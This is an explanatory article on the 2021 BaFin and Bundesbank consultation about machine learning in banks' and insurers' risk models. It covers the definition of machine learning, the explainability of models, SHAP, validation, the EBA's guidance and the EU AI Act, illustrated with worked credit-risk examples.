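# The Bundesbank and BaFin consultation on machine learning in risk models

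## The consultation, who took part and the models it covered

In July 2021 Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, and its central bank, the Bundesbank, opened a consultation on machine learning in risk models. They put a discussion paper and 17 questions to banks and insurers, collected answers until the end of September, and published a summary in February 2022. Banks and insurers use risk models to estimate how much they could lose, for example because borrowers fail to repay. A bank's capital is roughly the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The law ties the amount of capital a bank must hold to the risks it runs, so a model that understates risk lets the bank hold too little.

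Banks had used statistical models to measure risk for years. Machine learning added methods that find patterns in data with few assumptions from the modeller. In their consultation paper *Machine learning in risk models* (2021), BaFin and the Bundesbank accepted that such methods could measure risk more accurately, and asked whether their existing ways of inspecting and approving models would still work. They did not press firms to adopt the technology, and wrote that the impetus had to come from the firms themselves.

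### The two authorities and the European Central Bank

BaFin, the Federal Financial Supervisory Authority, supervises banks, insurers and other financial firms. It shares the supervision of banks with the Bundesbank under Section 7 of the German Banking Act. According to the Bundesbank's *Cooperation with the Federal Financial Supervisory Authority*, Bundesbank staff do most of the operational work. They evaluate the banks' documents, audit reports and annual accounts, and carry out on-site inspections. BaFin is primarily responsible for the legal acts.

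The largest banks come under a third authority, the European Central Bank (ECB), which has directly supervised every "significant" bank in the euro area since 4 November 2014. According to the Bundesbank's *Cooperation in the Single Supervisory Mechanism*, a bank is significant if its assets reach €30 billion or 20% of national gross domestic product, or if it is among the three largest in its country. Joint teams from the ECB, BaFin and the Bundesbank supervise these banks day to day. Mondaq, a publisher of legal guides, counted 22 German banks and banking groups under direct ECB supervision at the start of 2022, while the Bundesbank puts the number of credit institutions in the country at around 1,400. Most German banks therefore answer to BaFin and the Bundesbank, but the two could not decide alone how supervisors would treat the largest banks' models.

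### Pillars, internal models and the probability of default

The rules for banks and insurers are both divided into "pillars". Pillar 1 sets the minimum capital a firm must hold. Pillar 2 covers the firm's own risk management and the supervisors' review of it. For German banks, the main Pillar 1 text is the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation. The main Pillar 2 text is MaRisk, a BaFin circular that sets minimum requirements for risk management but gives firms more freedom in how they meet them.

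Under Pillar 1, a bank can calculate its required capital using standard values from the rulebook or, if it gets permission, its own internal model. For credit risk, the risk that borrowers do not repay, the internal-model route is called the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. The bank sorts its borrowers into rating grades and feeds its own estimates of credit risk into the capital formula. The most important of these estimates is the probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower defaults within a year.

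A small invented portfolio shows what hangs on it. A bank has lent €100,000 to each of 1,000 firms, €100 million in all. When a borrower defaults, the bank recovers 60% of the loan, so its loss given default is 40%. The expected loss for a year is then:

expected loss = PD × loss given default × exposure

With a PD of 2%, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.40 × €100 million, or €800,000, which corresponds to twenty defaults that each cost the bank €40,000. If a new model puts the PD at 1%, the expected loss drops to €400,000, although nothing about the borrowers has changed. The PD also enters the formula for the capital that has to cover losses beyond the expected ones, so required capital drops too, though by less than half. If 1% is the better estimate, the bank has freed capital that it did not need. If 2% was right, it now holds less capital than the rules intend, and the error may become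 apparent only when the firms default.

Supervisors regularly find faults in such models. The ECB launched 77 investigations of internal models in 2025, 66 of them on credit risk. Each investigation produced 16 findings on average, and almost half were of high severity. In PD modelling, close to two-thirds of the severe findings concerned risk quantification and the structure of the rating system.

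### A logistic regression and a neural network

To show what machine learning changes, BaFin and the Bundesbank described two fictitious rating systems, both of which estimate PDs under the IRB approach.

The first uses logistic regression, a conventional statistical method. It takes a few variables, such as a firm's debt and profits, from orderly tables, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results to get a score z. The formula 1/(1 + e^−z) then turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1. The modeller fixes the form of the relationship in advance, and the data determine only the weights. A positive weight on debt means that more debt leads to a higher PD, and a reader can work out how much higher from the model.

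The second system uses a neural network with several layers, which takes in many variables, including unstructured data such as text. Each layer computes a large number of weighted sums, applies a non-linear function to them and passes the results to the next layer. During training, an algorithm adjusts all the weights until the network's output closely fits past defaults. The network can therefore learn, for example, that heavy debt is harmless for one kind of firm and ruinous for another, without anyone programming that rule. However, individual weights no longer mean much, and people cannot readily follow how the input leads to the output, so such a model is called a black box. In the authorities' example, the bank seldom retrains the network and combines its results with those of conventional models to estimate the PD.

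Machine learning differs from older methods in degree. A logistic regression, for example, also learns its weights from data. The Bundesbank and BaFin saw no clear line between old and new methods, which is one reason they did not define machine learning.

### From the 2018 report to the joint paper

BaFin had been working on the subject for three years by then. Its first large publication was a study with the Boston Consulting Group, the advisory firm Partnerschaft Deutschland and the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. According to BaFin's *Big Data und Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the regulator published the study on 15 June 2018 and put it out for consultation on 16 July. The study covered financial stability, the supervision of markets and firms, and consumer protection. BaFin reported on the replies on 28 February 2019.

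Consumer advocates, politicians and people in the industry were urging BaFin to approve algorithms before financial firms used them. BaFin declined in the March 2020 issue of its journal, and an English version of the article followed on 28 April. BaFin (2020) argued that reviewing algorithms on a large scale was not feasible and, for most of them, would hardly be worthwhile. An algorithm that suits one setting may give useless results in another, and its output depends on the data it receives, so approving the algorithm alone would prove little. BaFin also had no legal basis for a general approval. It added that approval procedures could stifle innovation and hold software to stricter standards than people who do comparable work.

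The same article describes the exception that is central to the later consultation. Internal models for required capital do need approval, under the Capital Requirements Regulation for banks and the Insurance Supervision Act for insurers. BaFin said this is because these models significantly affect the firm's resilience, and so potentially financial stability. Even for these models, BaFin examines whether a procedure suits its purpose in a given firm, and does not approve the algorithm for general use.

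In November 2020 the Bundesbank published a discussion paper without BaFin, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in the Financial Sector*, which consists of twelve "considerations" on how banking supervisors might approach the technology. The paper agrees with BaFin on approval but explains the exception for internal models differently. A bank with an internal model needs individual permission because it departs from the standardised rules and defines its own method for calculating regulatory capital. Under Pillar 2, by contrast, a general duty to seek approval would have created "massive administrative burdens".

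BaFin followed on 15 June 2021 with 16 pages of principles for algorithms in decision-making, from the choice of data to the use of the results. It promised in the announcement, *Big data and artificial intelligence* (2021), to publish a joint paper with the Bundesbank by mid-July on the narrower subject of Pillar 1 and Pillar 2 models. This consultation paper came out on 15 July as BaFin's Consultation 11/2021, with replies due by 30 September. BaFin released the results paper on 18 February 2022 with a short notice, *Machine learning in risk models* (2022).

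### What the authorities asked, and what they left out

The consultation paper covers solvency supervision, which checks whether firms can bear their losses. This includes internal models under Pillar 1 and risk management under Pillar 2. The paper is mostly about banks, but BaFin and the Bundesbank said its points also apply in principle to insurers. They grouped their questions, lettered a to q, into five blocks.

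| Questions | Subject | What the authorities wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| a–d | Characteristics of machine learning | Whether supervisors can do without a strict definition; which characteristics to add or drop; where firms use the methods or plan to |
| e–h | Existing rules and practice | Whether current rules hinder the methods or conflict with the EU's draft AI Regulation; whether European guidelines on automated credit decisions suit other Pillar 2 models; what else in supervisory practice needs adjusting; whether the methods bring special risks for IT and outsourcing, or from deliberate attacks on a model |
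| i–j | Data | What makes it hard to select data and ensure their quality, and where machine learning helps |
| k–n | Explainability | How a black box affects the checking of a model; how much performance is worth against explainability; what techniques for explaining models can contribute |
| o–q | Changes to models | What questions arise when firms adjust a model; whether some models need very frequent retraining; how modellers, validators and data scientists should work together |

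The list omits ethics and consumer protection. The authorities wrote that they would disregard both because these played "a relatively minor role" in this context. The Bundesbank had explained more fully the year before that its supervisory mandate concerns prudential risks, meaning threats to the soundness of banks. Ethical failings matter to that mandate only indirectly, when they expose a bank to operational losses or damage its business model. The Bundesbank left other ethical questions to consumer protection supervision and the use of particular data to the data protection authorities.

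The consultation dealt with how accurately a model predicts defaults, but not with whether it treats some groups of applicants unfairly, which an accurate model can still do. The consultation could not exclude fairness completely, because the European Commission's draft AI Regulation placed special emphasis on consumer protection and the authorities expected to have to fit the new requirements into Pillars 1 and 2.

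### Who replied, and what survives of the replies

Firms could answer only on a set questionnaire. BaFin announced in the cover letter, *Konsultation 11/2021* (2021), that it and the Bundesbank would evaluate the replies, discuss them with the industry at a workshop, and publish an anonymised and aggregated summary, but not the individual replies.

*Machine learning in risk models*, the results paper in which BaFin and the Bundesbank summarised the responses, says that the respondents were associations, including the central associations of the banking and insurance industries, and individual insurers, banks, management consultancies and technology companies. It does not give the number of respondents, either in total or by kind. When it reports the view of "the majority of respondents", a reader cannot tell how many replies that means, or whether an association representing hundreds of banks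 was given the same weight as a single consultancy. An annex contains roughly seventy quotations, sorted by question, without saying who wrote them.

The consultation centred on Pillar 1 risk models, but respondents reported using machine learning in only a few of them. They also reported using it to detect fraud and money laundering, in credit processes and in product pricing. Some firms used it for challenger models, which run beside the official model as a check on it. Because most firms had not yet built machine learning models for Pillar 1, much of what BaFin and the Bundesbank collected on such models is opinion.

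One reply is public in full. The savings banks association filed it on behalf of the German Banking Industry Committee (Die Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft), the joint body of the country's banking associations. The Committee wrote its answers in the German questionnaire, BaFin and Bundesbank's *Maschinelles Lernen in Risikomodellen* (2021). It reported that its members had made limited use of machine learning so far, though banks were working on using it to help select variables and on benchmark models to compare with their existing credit risk models.

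At least a dozen of the anonymous quotations in the annex closely match the German text, including one that compares a complex model to clockwork. A reader who assumes that each quotation comes from a different respondent will therefore overestimate how many firms and associations are quoted.

The English version mistranslates one of the Committee's complaints. The Committee wrote that supervisors demand a degree of traceability and measurability "die nicht geboten scheint" ("that does not seem warranted"). The English annex says that this degree of transparency "does not appear to be available", which reads as if the banks were admitting that they could not provide it. The translator probably confused two meanings of "geboten", which can mean "called for" or "offered". In their summary, BaFin and the Bundesbank kept closer to the original and noted that some respondents viewed these requirements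 critically.

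## Existing rules and a list of characteristics instead of a definition

The first question in the consultation was whether supervisors could do without a strict definition of machine learning. BaFin and the Bundesbank believed they could. No clear boundary separates older statistical methods from machine learning, so any dividing line would be arbitrary. The rules for risk models are also technology-neutral, so they apply whatever technique a model uses. An inspector therefore does not need to decide whether a model counts as machine learning before examining it.

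### Where a definition would draw the line

BaFin and the Bundesbank listed eleven definitions of machine learning by researchers, regulators and technology companies in an annex to the consultation paper. One of them covers any method that automatically detects patterns in data and uses them to predict future data. A logistic regression does this when it learns its weights from past defaults. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, adds that the algorithm must improve "with limited or no human intervention". A logistic regression might not meet that requirement, because a modeller usually picks its variables.

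Some models that insurers already used are just as hard to classify. Insurers need to know how their capital would change if market, credit and other risks shifted together, and some approximate this with a polynomial. An algorithm repeatedly adds or removes a term, refits the polynomial and uses a statistical criterion to judge whether the change was worthwhile. According to the authorities, specifying such a model can take about as much computing power as training a neural network.

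Newer methods usually differ in the size of their hypothesis space, the set of all input-output relationships that a learning method could select during training. Counting parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, gives a rough idea of the difference. A logistic regression with 10 inputs has one weight for each input and a constant, which makes 11 parameters. A neural network might have 100 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and one output. Every unit has a weight for each value it receives and a constant of its own:

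- First hidden layer: 100 × 64 + 64 = 6,464
- Second hidden layer: 64 × 32 + 32 = 2,080
- Output: 32 + 1 = 33

A cut-off at some number of parameters would not make a good definition either. The network has 8,577 parameters, and a logistic regression with 8,576 inputs would have just as many. But each input in the regression could only raise the PD or only lower it, while the network could learn that fast growth makes a firm safer up to a point and riskier beyond it.

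### The case for the existing rules

The argument that existing rules cover most of the risk goes back to the first six of the twelve considerations in the 2020 discussion paper. In consideration 1, the Bundesbank advised supervisors to use the existing framework as far as possible, and legislators to change the law only where necessary. Pillar 1 already has detailed requirements for each type of risk. The Pillar 2 rules are more general, but most of them, such as proper documentation and reporting to management, make as much sense for a neural network as for a regression. Considerations 2 and 3 limit prior approval to Pillar 1 and leave most ethical questions to other authorities.

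The core of the argument, in Consideration 4, is that "banking supervision is no algorithm supervision". Supervisors are concerned with what can go wrong in the banking business that relies on a model, and the bank remains accountable for it. How closely they examine the model should depend on the risk, so they will not always need to study the mathematics. On this view, a simple regression that determines the capital for a whole mortgage book deserves more attention than a neural network that sorts incoming mail.

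In consideration 5, the Bundesbank warned that "artificial intelligence" had become a marketing term and said supervisors should look at what a product does. It did not count fixed if-then rules or models built on the modeller's own hypotheses as machine learning, even if they were complex. Under consideration 6, a bank must manage the risks properly whether it builds a model or buys it. If the bank relies on an outside provider for something critical, supervisors may also inspect the provider. The Bundesbank also saw a risk to the financial system if many banks adopted the same pooled solution.

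The Bundesbank's position on definitions changed between the two papers. In 2020 it borrowed the Financial Stability Board's definition of machine learning, and in a margin note it called for "a consistent definition of AI" and for tracking the applications that fall under it. Eight months later, it and BaFin did without a definition. A bank that wants an inventory of its machine learning models must therefore decide for itself which models to include, and two banks may decide differently. If they do, a supervisor who asks how widely banks use machine learning will be adding up figures based on different definitions.

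### Eleven characteristics in three dimensions

BaFin and the Bundesbank listed eleven characteristics instead of giving a definition. They grouped these into three dimensions and asked how pronounced each characteristic is in a given model.

| Dimension | Characteristics | Effect on the intensity of inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Methodology and data | Size and complexity of the hypothesis space; how complex the training is; adaptivity; the sources, types and volume of the data | Raise it, because together they describe how complex the model is and so how likely it is to mislead |
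| Use of the output | Importance in the model; area of application; degree of automation | Raise it, because they describe how much depends on the result |
| Outsourcing and IT | Outsourcing; IT infrastructure | None, because general rules on outsourcing and IT already cover them |

Complexity of training is the least obvious item. A logistic regression normally has one best set of weights, and any sound algorithm finds it. A neural network usually has many sets that fit about equally well, and chance can influence which one training reaches. Two training runs on the same data may therefore give the same borrower different PDs. The German Banking Industry Committee pointed out in its answers to the BaFin and Bundesbank questionnaire that modellers can fix the "seed", the starting number for the random steps, to make a result reproducible. An inspector can then repeat the run, but does not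 know whether another seed would have produced a better model.

Adaptivity, or how readily a method adjusts to new data, matters mainly because model changes may need approval. The data characteristics cover the number of sources, the volume of data, and the use of text or artificially generated data. More complex data lead to more scrutiny of the dataset.

How the output is used can matter as much as the method. A neural network may produce the official result, or it may only fill gaps in the data or check the official model. Automation matters because errors can feed directly into decisions if nobody monitors the process well enough, although the authorities noted that human-controlled processes also have risks.

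The two fictitious rating systems show how the list works. Both have the same area of application. The neural network has a larger hypothesis space, heavier training and more varied data, which all call for closer inspection. But the bank seldom retrains it, and its importance is limited because conventional models also contribute to the final estimate. A supervisor would have more reason to worry about a network that retrained itself every week and set the PD alone. The logistic regression is simple in every respect, but it produces the PD on its own.

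The authorities attached no weights or thresholds to the characteristics. A bank planning a model can see which characteristics will attract attention, but not how much. In the results paper, BaFin and the Bundesbank added only that some combinations might need more attention than others, but did not name them.

### Broad approval and the banks' objections

Respondents broadly agreed that supervisors should not prescribe an explicit definition, and most considered the existing rules sufficient. Not all of them understood the approach in the same way. One anonymous respondent welcomed it because supervisors could then treat established statistical methods differently from new machine learning methods, but this would require a distinction that the authorities had declined to make.

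In its reply to the BaFin and Bundesbank questionnaire, the Committee rejected a strict definition but called a broad one desirable, so its position was also less simple than the summary suggests. The annex to the German results paper contains the rejection word for word but omits the preceding sentence, in which the Committee asked for a broad definition. The Committee understood machine learning as a method that fits a mathematical model with free parameters to data so that the expected error on new data is as small as possible. Logistic regression arguably meets this description, which is consistent with the Committee's remark that machine learning is nothing new.

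The Committee's main objection was that the listed characteristics matter in developing any model, not just those that use machine learning. It argued that the mathematics and the data need not be more complex than in traditional methods, and that how often a model needs new data depends on its use. Under its English abbreviation, GBIC, the Committee later made the same point about complexity to the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that works out much of the detail in the common rules for banks.

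The objection is correct, but it barely weakens the approach. BaFin and the Bundesbank had written only that the characteristics are often especially pronounced in machine learning, and had acknowledged that existing models have them too. If the characteristics create the risk, a complex traditional model should receive the same scrutiny as an equally complex neural network. The objection would be serious if inspectors used the list only for models already labelled machine learning, because the label would then serve as a definition.

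Respondents also wanted to drop outsourcing and IT from the list. In the German version of the results paper, BaFin and the Bundesbank reported the view that outsourcing and IT come under a supervisory framework of their own, independent of machine learning. The English version reverses this reasoning, stating that outsourcing and IT would not be subject to such a framework.

The Committee complained that inspectors demand more traceability and measurability than seems warranted. This is a more serious challenge to the claim that existing rules suffice. The German results paper reproduces the complaint word for word, so the error in the English version arose in translation. The Committee did not ask for new rules and said supervisory practice needed no general adjustment. But it warned that the ECB's detailed guide to internal models might rule out some methods, because not every method can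 supply all the quality measures the guide requires.

A rule can be technology-neutral in its wording and still favour one technology. For example, an inspector might ask for the statistical significance of each variable, which is a standard output of logistic regression but has no direct equivalent in a neural network. The Committee gave no example of a model that had failed for such a reason, so the extent of the problem is unclear.

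### The European Banking Authority's guidance

Other complaints concerned how supervisors applied the rules. *EBA to consult on banks' machine learning use*, an article in the trade publication WatersTechnology, reported claims that national regulators created an uneven playing field by applying existing rules differently. The EBA then published its *Discussion paper on machine learning for IRB models* (2021) on 11 November, while BaFin and the Bundesbank were still evaluating the replies to their own consultation. The EBA wanted to set expectations for how machine learning models could comply with the Capital Requirements Regulation, and took comments until 11 February 2022. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a lobby group for large banks, replied that uncertainty about supervisors' expectations was one of the main challenges.

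In its August 2023 follow-up, *Machine learning for IRB models* (2023), the EBA kept the existing capital rules and explained how they apply to complex models. For example, the regulation already requires a bank to compare a model's predictions with outcomes on data from outside the development sample. The EBA recommended particular care with this comparison because machine learning models are prone to overfitting, or learning accidental patterns in the training data that do not hold for new data. It also advised banks to avoid very large numbers of variables, unstructured data and complicated methods where simpler choices work about as well. When it announced the report, the EBA (2023) said respondents had broadly supported its recommendations.

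To give this advice, the EBA had to say which models it meant. In earlier work, it had used a definition from an international IT standard that covers any process using algorithms to learn from existing data and predict outcomes, which would include logistic regression. In the 2023 report, the EBA limited the term "machine learning" to models that have many parameters, need large volumes of data and can represent non-linear relationships, and it left out regression. This is a definition, but it consists of characteristics without exact thresholds.

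The German authorities were largely right that capital models did not need a new law. But banks needed more guidance than the neutral wording of the existing rules gave them, and both MaRisk and the ECB's guide to internal models now mention AI or machine learning by name.

### How much machine learning banks use for capital

By February 2022, BaFin and the Bundesbank had found only a few machine learning methods in Pillar 1 models. Eighteen months later, the EBA described a similar situation across the EU. Most banks with internal models for credit risk used variants of regression to determine their capital, and fewer used decision trees, random forests (which combine many decision trees) or other machine learning techniques. The EBA attributed this partly to doubts about whether the techniques could meet the rules. Neither the EBA nor the German authorities gave the number of approved models,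 so their findings do not show whether use had grown, and they do not cover approvals since 2023.

The EBA received only 14 responses, eight of them from associations, and advised caution in interpreting them. They indicate that banks used, or planned to use, machine learning mainly to rank borrowers by risk, and much less to assign a PD to each rating grade. One respondent explained that a ranking can rely on a short data history, while the PD for a grade must reflect a long-run average, and new kinds of data often do not go back far enough to calculate one. Banks also used machine learning to select variables and to build challenger models.

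Few respondents mentioned using machine learning to value collateral, such as the property behind a mortgage. Supervisors in several countries suspected that banks did so more often than the responses indicated, and knew of projects under way. A count of models that produce the official probability of default (PD) would miss these uses, even though the value of collateral affects how much a bank loses when a borrower defaults.

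### Credit scoring and capital models under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, departs from technology-neutral regulation because its duties depend on whether a product is an "AI system". The authorities' worry about arbitrary definitions proved justified even before the Act was agreed. According to the EBA, the member states' version narrowed the Commission's definition to exclude simple models.

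The Act imposes its most extensive duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III, which lists many of them, includes systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals or set their credit scores. This entry does not cover models that rate only companies. Under recital 58, which guides interpretation of the Act but is not binding, systems that calculate the capital requirements of banks and insurers should not count as high-risk. The EBA had called for a clarification along these lines in 2023.

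The distinction is harder to apply when one model serves both purposes. Suppose a bank estimates a consumer's PD at 3% and uses this figure both to calculate its capital and to decide whether to grant the loan. The capital calculation is not high-risk under the Act, but the credit decision is. The bank cannot simply build two unrelated models, because the "use test" in the Capital Requirements Regulation requires internal ratings to play an essential role in risk management and credit approval. The EBA noted that one could read this as requiring a single rating for each borrower. Duties that apply to the credit decision may then also affect the capital model.

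The EBA compared the draft Act with the banking rules and found that most requirements overlapped. Some of the rest would only add paperwork, such as keeping technical documentation for ten years, but human oversight and tests for bias could affect how the model performs. For instance, if a bank removed a variable because it disadvantaged a group of applicants, the PDs would change, and so would the required capital.

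The EBA argued that a model that works well and separates customers by credit risk does not in itself violate fundamental rights. This is a bank regulator's reading of a law with a wider purpose, and the EBA acknowledged that people might disagree about what counts as discrimination. It also wrote that the capital rules were not intended to address unlawful discrimination. The claim that existing rules are enough is therefore much stronger for solvency, the subject of the German consultation, than for the treatment of borrowers.

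The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the regulation postponed the duties for Annex III systems, including credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Clancy's (2026) *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* reported that banks welcomed the extra time to prepare, but that from August 2026 they still had to tell customers when they used chatbots.

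### BaFin's new powers

Two days after the Omnibus took effect, BaFin gained powers over AI that it had lacked during the consultation. Germany's law implementing the AI Act, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), was published on 28 July and entered into force the next day. Reuters' *Germany’s financial watchdog to monitor AI use at banks and insurers* (2026) reported BaFin's announcement that it would begin overseeing how banks and insurers use AI. BaFin is now the market surveillance authority, which checks compliance with the AI Act, for systems directly linked to regulated financial activities. According to the consultancy usd's *Bafin to Supervise AI in the Financial Sector* (2026), BaFin intends to coordinate this work closely with its ongoing supervision of firms' soundness.

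The Committee had written to the Bundestag about the extent of BaFin's role while the law was still a bill. In the letter, Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft's *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (2026), it accepted that the AI Act provides a framework for using AI with legal certainty, but called the Act's requirements very extensive and in parts overly detailed and formalistic. In 2021, the banks had made no such general complaint about the existing rules.

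BaFin's new role changes little for a model that only calculates capital, since the power to approve or reject it still comes from the banking and insurance rules. A rating model for consumers will be subject to both those rules and the AI Act from December 2027. At Germany's largest banks, the ECB will decide whether such a model is good enough to calculate capital, while BaFin will check whether its use in lending complies with the AI Act.

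## How explainable a model must be and how it is validated

A bank that wants to estimate default probabilities with a neural network must convince supervisors that the network is sound, although nobody can follow all its calculations. In their consultation paper, BaFin and the Bundesbank described the black box as a trade-off for better performance and accepted that higher predictive power can justify it. But modellers have to show that the gain is worth the loss of comprehensibility, and the added risk matters more the more the bank relies on the model.

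### When a black box is acceptable

The Bundesbank had already written in consideration 7 of the 2020 discussion paper that a black box is not a "no go" if the risks remain under control. It gave four reasons for judging each use separately. First, not every use needs a perfect explanation. Second, different people need different explanations. A developer looks for bias in the data, while a loan officer needs an argument to give the customer. Third, human decisions are not fully explainable either, but a person takes responsibility for them. Fourth, conventional models can also produce results that are far from obvious.

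In consideration 11, the Bundesbank concluded that if personal responsibility makes opaque human decisions tolerable, somebody must also be responsible for a model's decisions. It said that people should examine samples chosen according to risk rather than check every decision, which they may not be able to understand, and that developers should monitor the model closely. The less transparent the model, the more important these controls become. A manager may still have to answer for decisions they cannot explain, so the quality of the controls matters a great deal.

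BaFin and the Bundesbank cared more about whether a model's overall behaviour is plausible than whether people can follow every step. In *Characteristics* (2022), Joachim Wuermeling, then a member of the Bundesbank's executive board, wrote that a "grey box" often strikes the right balance between the need for explanation and freedom in modelling.

Twelve days earlier, at a financial technology festival held by BaFin and the Bundesbank, Wuermeling had suggested judging a model by simple questions: whether there is a logical relationship between input and output, whether the model behaves as expected where people can verify its decisions, and, in short, whether it makes sense. An examiner can answer the second question fairly objectively. The other answers depend on what the examiner already believes about borrowers, but a neural network is most valuable when it finds something experts did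 not expect.

### What a SHAP value leaves out

XAI methods are meant to replace some of this judgement with numbers. The Bundesbank named two popular ones, LIME and SHAP. LIME creates many slightly altered copies of one borrower's data, records the PD that the model gives each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model describes how the complex model behaves only for similar borrowers. SHAP divides the difference between a borrower's PD and a baseline among the borrower's characteristics. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it.

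Take an invented model with two yes-or-no inputs, high debt and past arrears:

| Borrower | Predicted PD |
|---|---|
| Neither (baseline) | 2% |
| High debt only | 4% |
| Arrears only | 6% |
| High debt and arrears | 14% |

The borrower with both problems is 12 percentage points above the baseline. SHAP adds the characteristics one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effect of each:

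- Debt first: debt adds 4 − 2 = 2 points, then arrears add 14 − 4 = 10.
- Arrears first: arrears add 6 − 2 = 4 points, then debt adds 14 − 6 = 8.

Debt therefore receives (2 + 8) / 2 = 5 points and arrears (10 + 4) / 2 = 7. The two values account for all 12 points, but they do not show that each problem raises the PD more when the other is present. On their own, debt adds 2 points and arrears 4, which would bring the PD to only 8%. The other 6 points come from the combination, and SHAP splits them equally between the two.

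A purely additive model that always adds 5 points for debt and 7 for arrears would have the same explanation for this borrower. But for a borrower with high debt only, it predicts 2 + 5 = 7% instead of 4%. An examiner who sees only the first explanation cannot tell the models apart. Explaining the prediction for the debt-only borrower as well would reveal the difference, because debt receives 2 points in the original model and 5 in the additive one. It therefore matters how many predictions a bank explains and how it selects them. BaFin and the Bundesbank listed this among the unsettled questions about XAI.

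Logistic regression can also produce such interactions, because it adds up scores, not PDs. If it gave the first three borrowers the same PDs of 2%, 4% and 6%, it would give the borrower with both problems a PD of about 11.5%, well above 8%. This supports the Bundesbank's point that conventional models can also produce results that are not obvious.

For a network with 100 inputs, the exact calculation would require predictions for 2^100 (about 10^30) combinations, so programs have to approximate it. Somebody also has to decide what it means for a characteristic to be absent, which is easy for arrears but hard for firm size, because every firm has a size. BaFin and the Bundesbank were therefore right to describe XAI methods as models with their own assumptions and weaknesses. In consideration 8, the Bundesbank concluded that XAI makes a black box less opaque but never fully transparent, and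 that a bank that doesn't use XAI needs other controls to compensate.

### Clockwork and a disputed trade-off

Replies to BaFin and the Bundesbank about explainable AI (XAI) ranged from "XAI solves the black box problem" to the view that it offers no fundamental solution. Respondents accepted XAI as a basis for expert judgement, but thought banks could apply it only to samples. They also considered it so laborious that a model would have to perform extraordinarily well to justify the effort. Because the methods were changing quickly, they thought it too early for supervisory standards.

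Two anonymous quotations show a deeper disagreement about black boxes. One respondent would never use a pure black box in a risk model unless XAI made it at least basically explainable. Another saw no problem with a black box as long as its output was stable and verifiable over time. The second view is risky for capital models, because a model can look stable through years of economic calm, but banks need the capital in downturns. Most respondents agreed that only the final output has to be explainable, not every intermediate step, which is close to the supervisors' position.

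In its reply to the BaFin and Bundesbank questionnaire, the German Banking Industry Committee objected to the term "black box". It preferred to compare a complex model to clockwork, in which an observer can see which wheels touch but cannot easily understand how the whole mechanism works. The comparison is fair, since a bank can inspect every weight in a network it has built, but it does not answer the supervisors' concern, which was not that the weights were hidden.

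The Committee argued, more usefully, that XAI cannot sufficiently explain a model, because the model's relationships are generally not causal. XAI can, however, test necessary conditions and so prove a model wrong. For example, if SHAP values showed that arrears lowered the PD, a validator would have good reason to distrust the model. If they show the expected 5 and 7 points, the model has passed one test, but the additive model that treats other borrowers quite differently would pass it too.

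The Committee was less consistent about whether explainability reduces performance. It said that it saw no trade-off between the two, and that the real challenge was to match the complexity of the method to that of the problem. But in its next answer it called the choice of how much complexity to accept a trade-off, and it later discussed "the trade-off between performance and explainability". The annex to the results paper quotes only the first statement. That statement makes sense where a simple model predicts as well as a complex one, because the bank then loses nothing by choosing the simple model. Whether the simple model predicts as well has to be measured for each use, and most respondents wanted to weigh performance against explainability in this way.

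A complex method is most likely to bring a real gain when it can use information that a regression cannot easily take in. The consultancy iason's *Argo Collection* (2025) summarises a study of peer-to-peer lending in which a language model turned borrowers' descriptions of their loan requests into a risk score. Adding this score to the conventional inputs of a model built from decision trees improved its predictions. However, such a score is hard to explain, and applicants might learn which phrases improve it.

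### Testing for overfitting

The less people understand about how a model works, the more they depend on testing its results. BaFin and the Bundesbank expected banks to choose validation methods that suit the model's structure, and saw a particular risk of overfitting because machine learning models have so many parameters.

In an out-of-sample test, the bank withholds some borrowers from training and checks the model's predictions for them. One common measure is how often the model rates a borrower who defaulted as riskier than one who did not. Suppose a neural network ranks 95% of such pairs correctly in the training data but only 76% among the withheld borrowers, while a logistic regression ranks 79% and 78% correctly. The network has learned many accidental patterns, and the regression is the better model despite its much lower training score.

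The withheld borrowers often come from the same years as the rest, so this test can fail to show that a pattern held only in those years. Backtesting compares earlier forecasts with what happened. A bank with 1,000 borrowers, each with a PD of 2%, expects 20 defaults in a year. If defaults were independent, 24 could easily be due to chance, but 40 would be very unlikely. But defaults cluster in recessions, so a single bad year is harder to interpret.

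Validators can also test hypothetical cases. They might enter a firm whose revenue has halved and check whether the PD rises by a plausible amount. They can run a traditional model alongside the network for comparison. If the two disagree sharply about a group of borrowers, validators know which borrowers to examine, though not which model is wrong. XAI can then help to find the cause. For example, if the network's PDs depend heavily on the month in which customers opened their accounts, it has probably picked up a coincidence in the data.

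In consideration 10, the Bundesbank asked banks to validate models initially, during operation and when there is a particular reason to, using measures suited to the purpose. The choice of measure matters because defaults are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 borrowers default. A model that never predicts a default classifies 98% of borrowers correctly but is useless. Another model flags 50 borrowers, 15 of whom default. It classifies only 96% of borrowers correctly, but its recall, the share of defaulters it flags, is 75%. Its precision, the share of flagged borrowers who default, is 30%. The Bundesbank put recall first for early warning systems, where missing a defaulter matters more than a false alarm, and precision first for credit decisions.

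### Believing in data

BaFin and the Bundesbank warned that machine learning encourages people to "believe in data". The methods reproduce whatever patterns they find, and seemingly good performance can hide a problem. In consideration 9, the Bundesbank said that a well-trained neural network reproduces unwarranted relationships as well as real ones, and that its opacity conceals poor data. At the BaFin and Bundesbank festival, Wuermeling gave the example of a Scottish football team whose automatic camera kept following an assistant referee's head instead of the ball.

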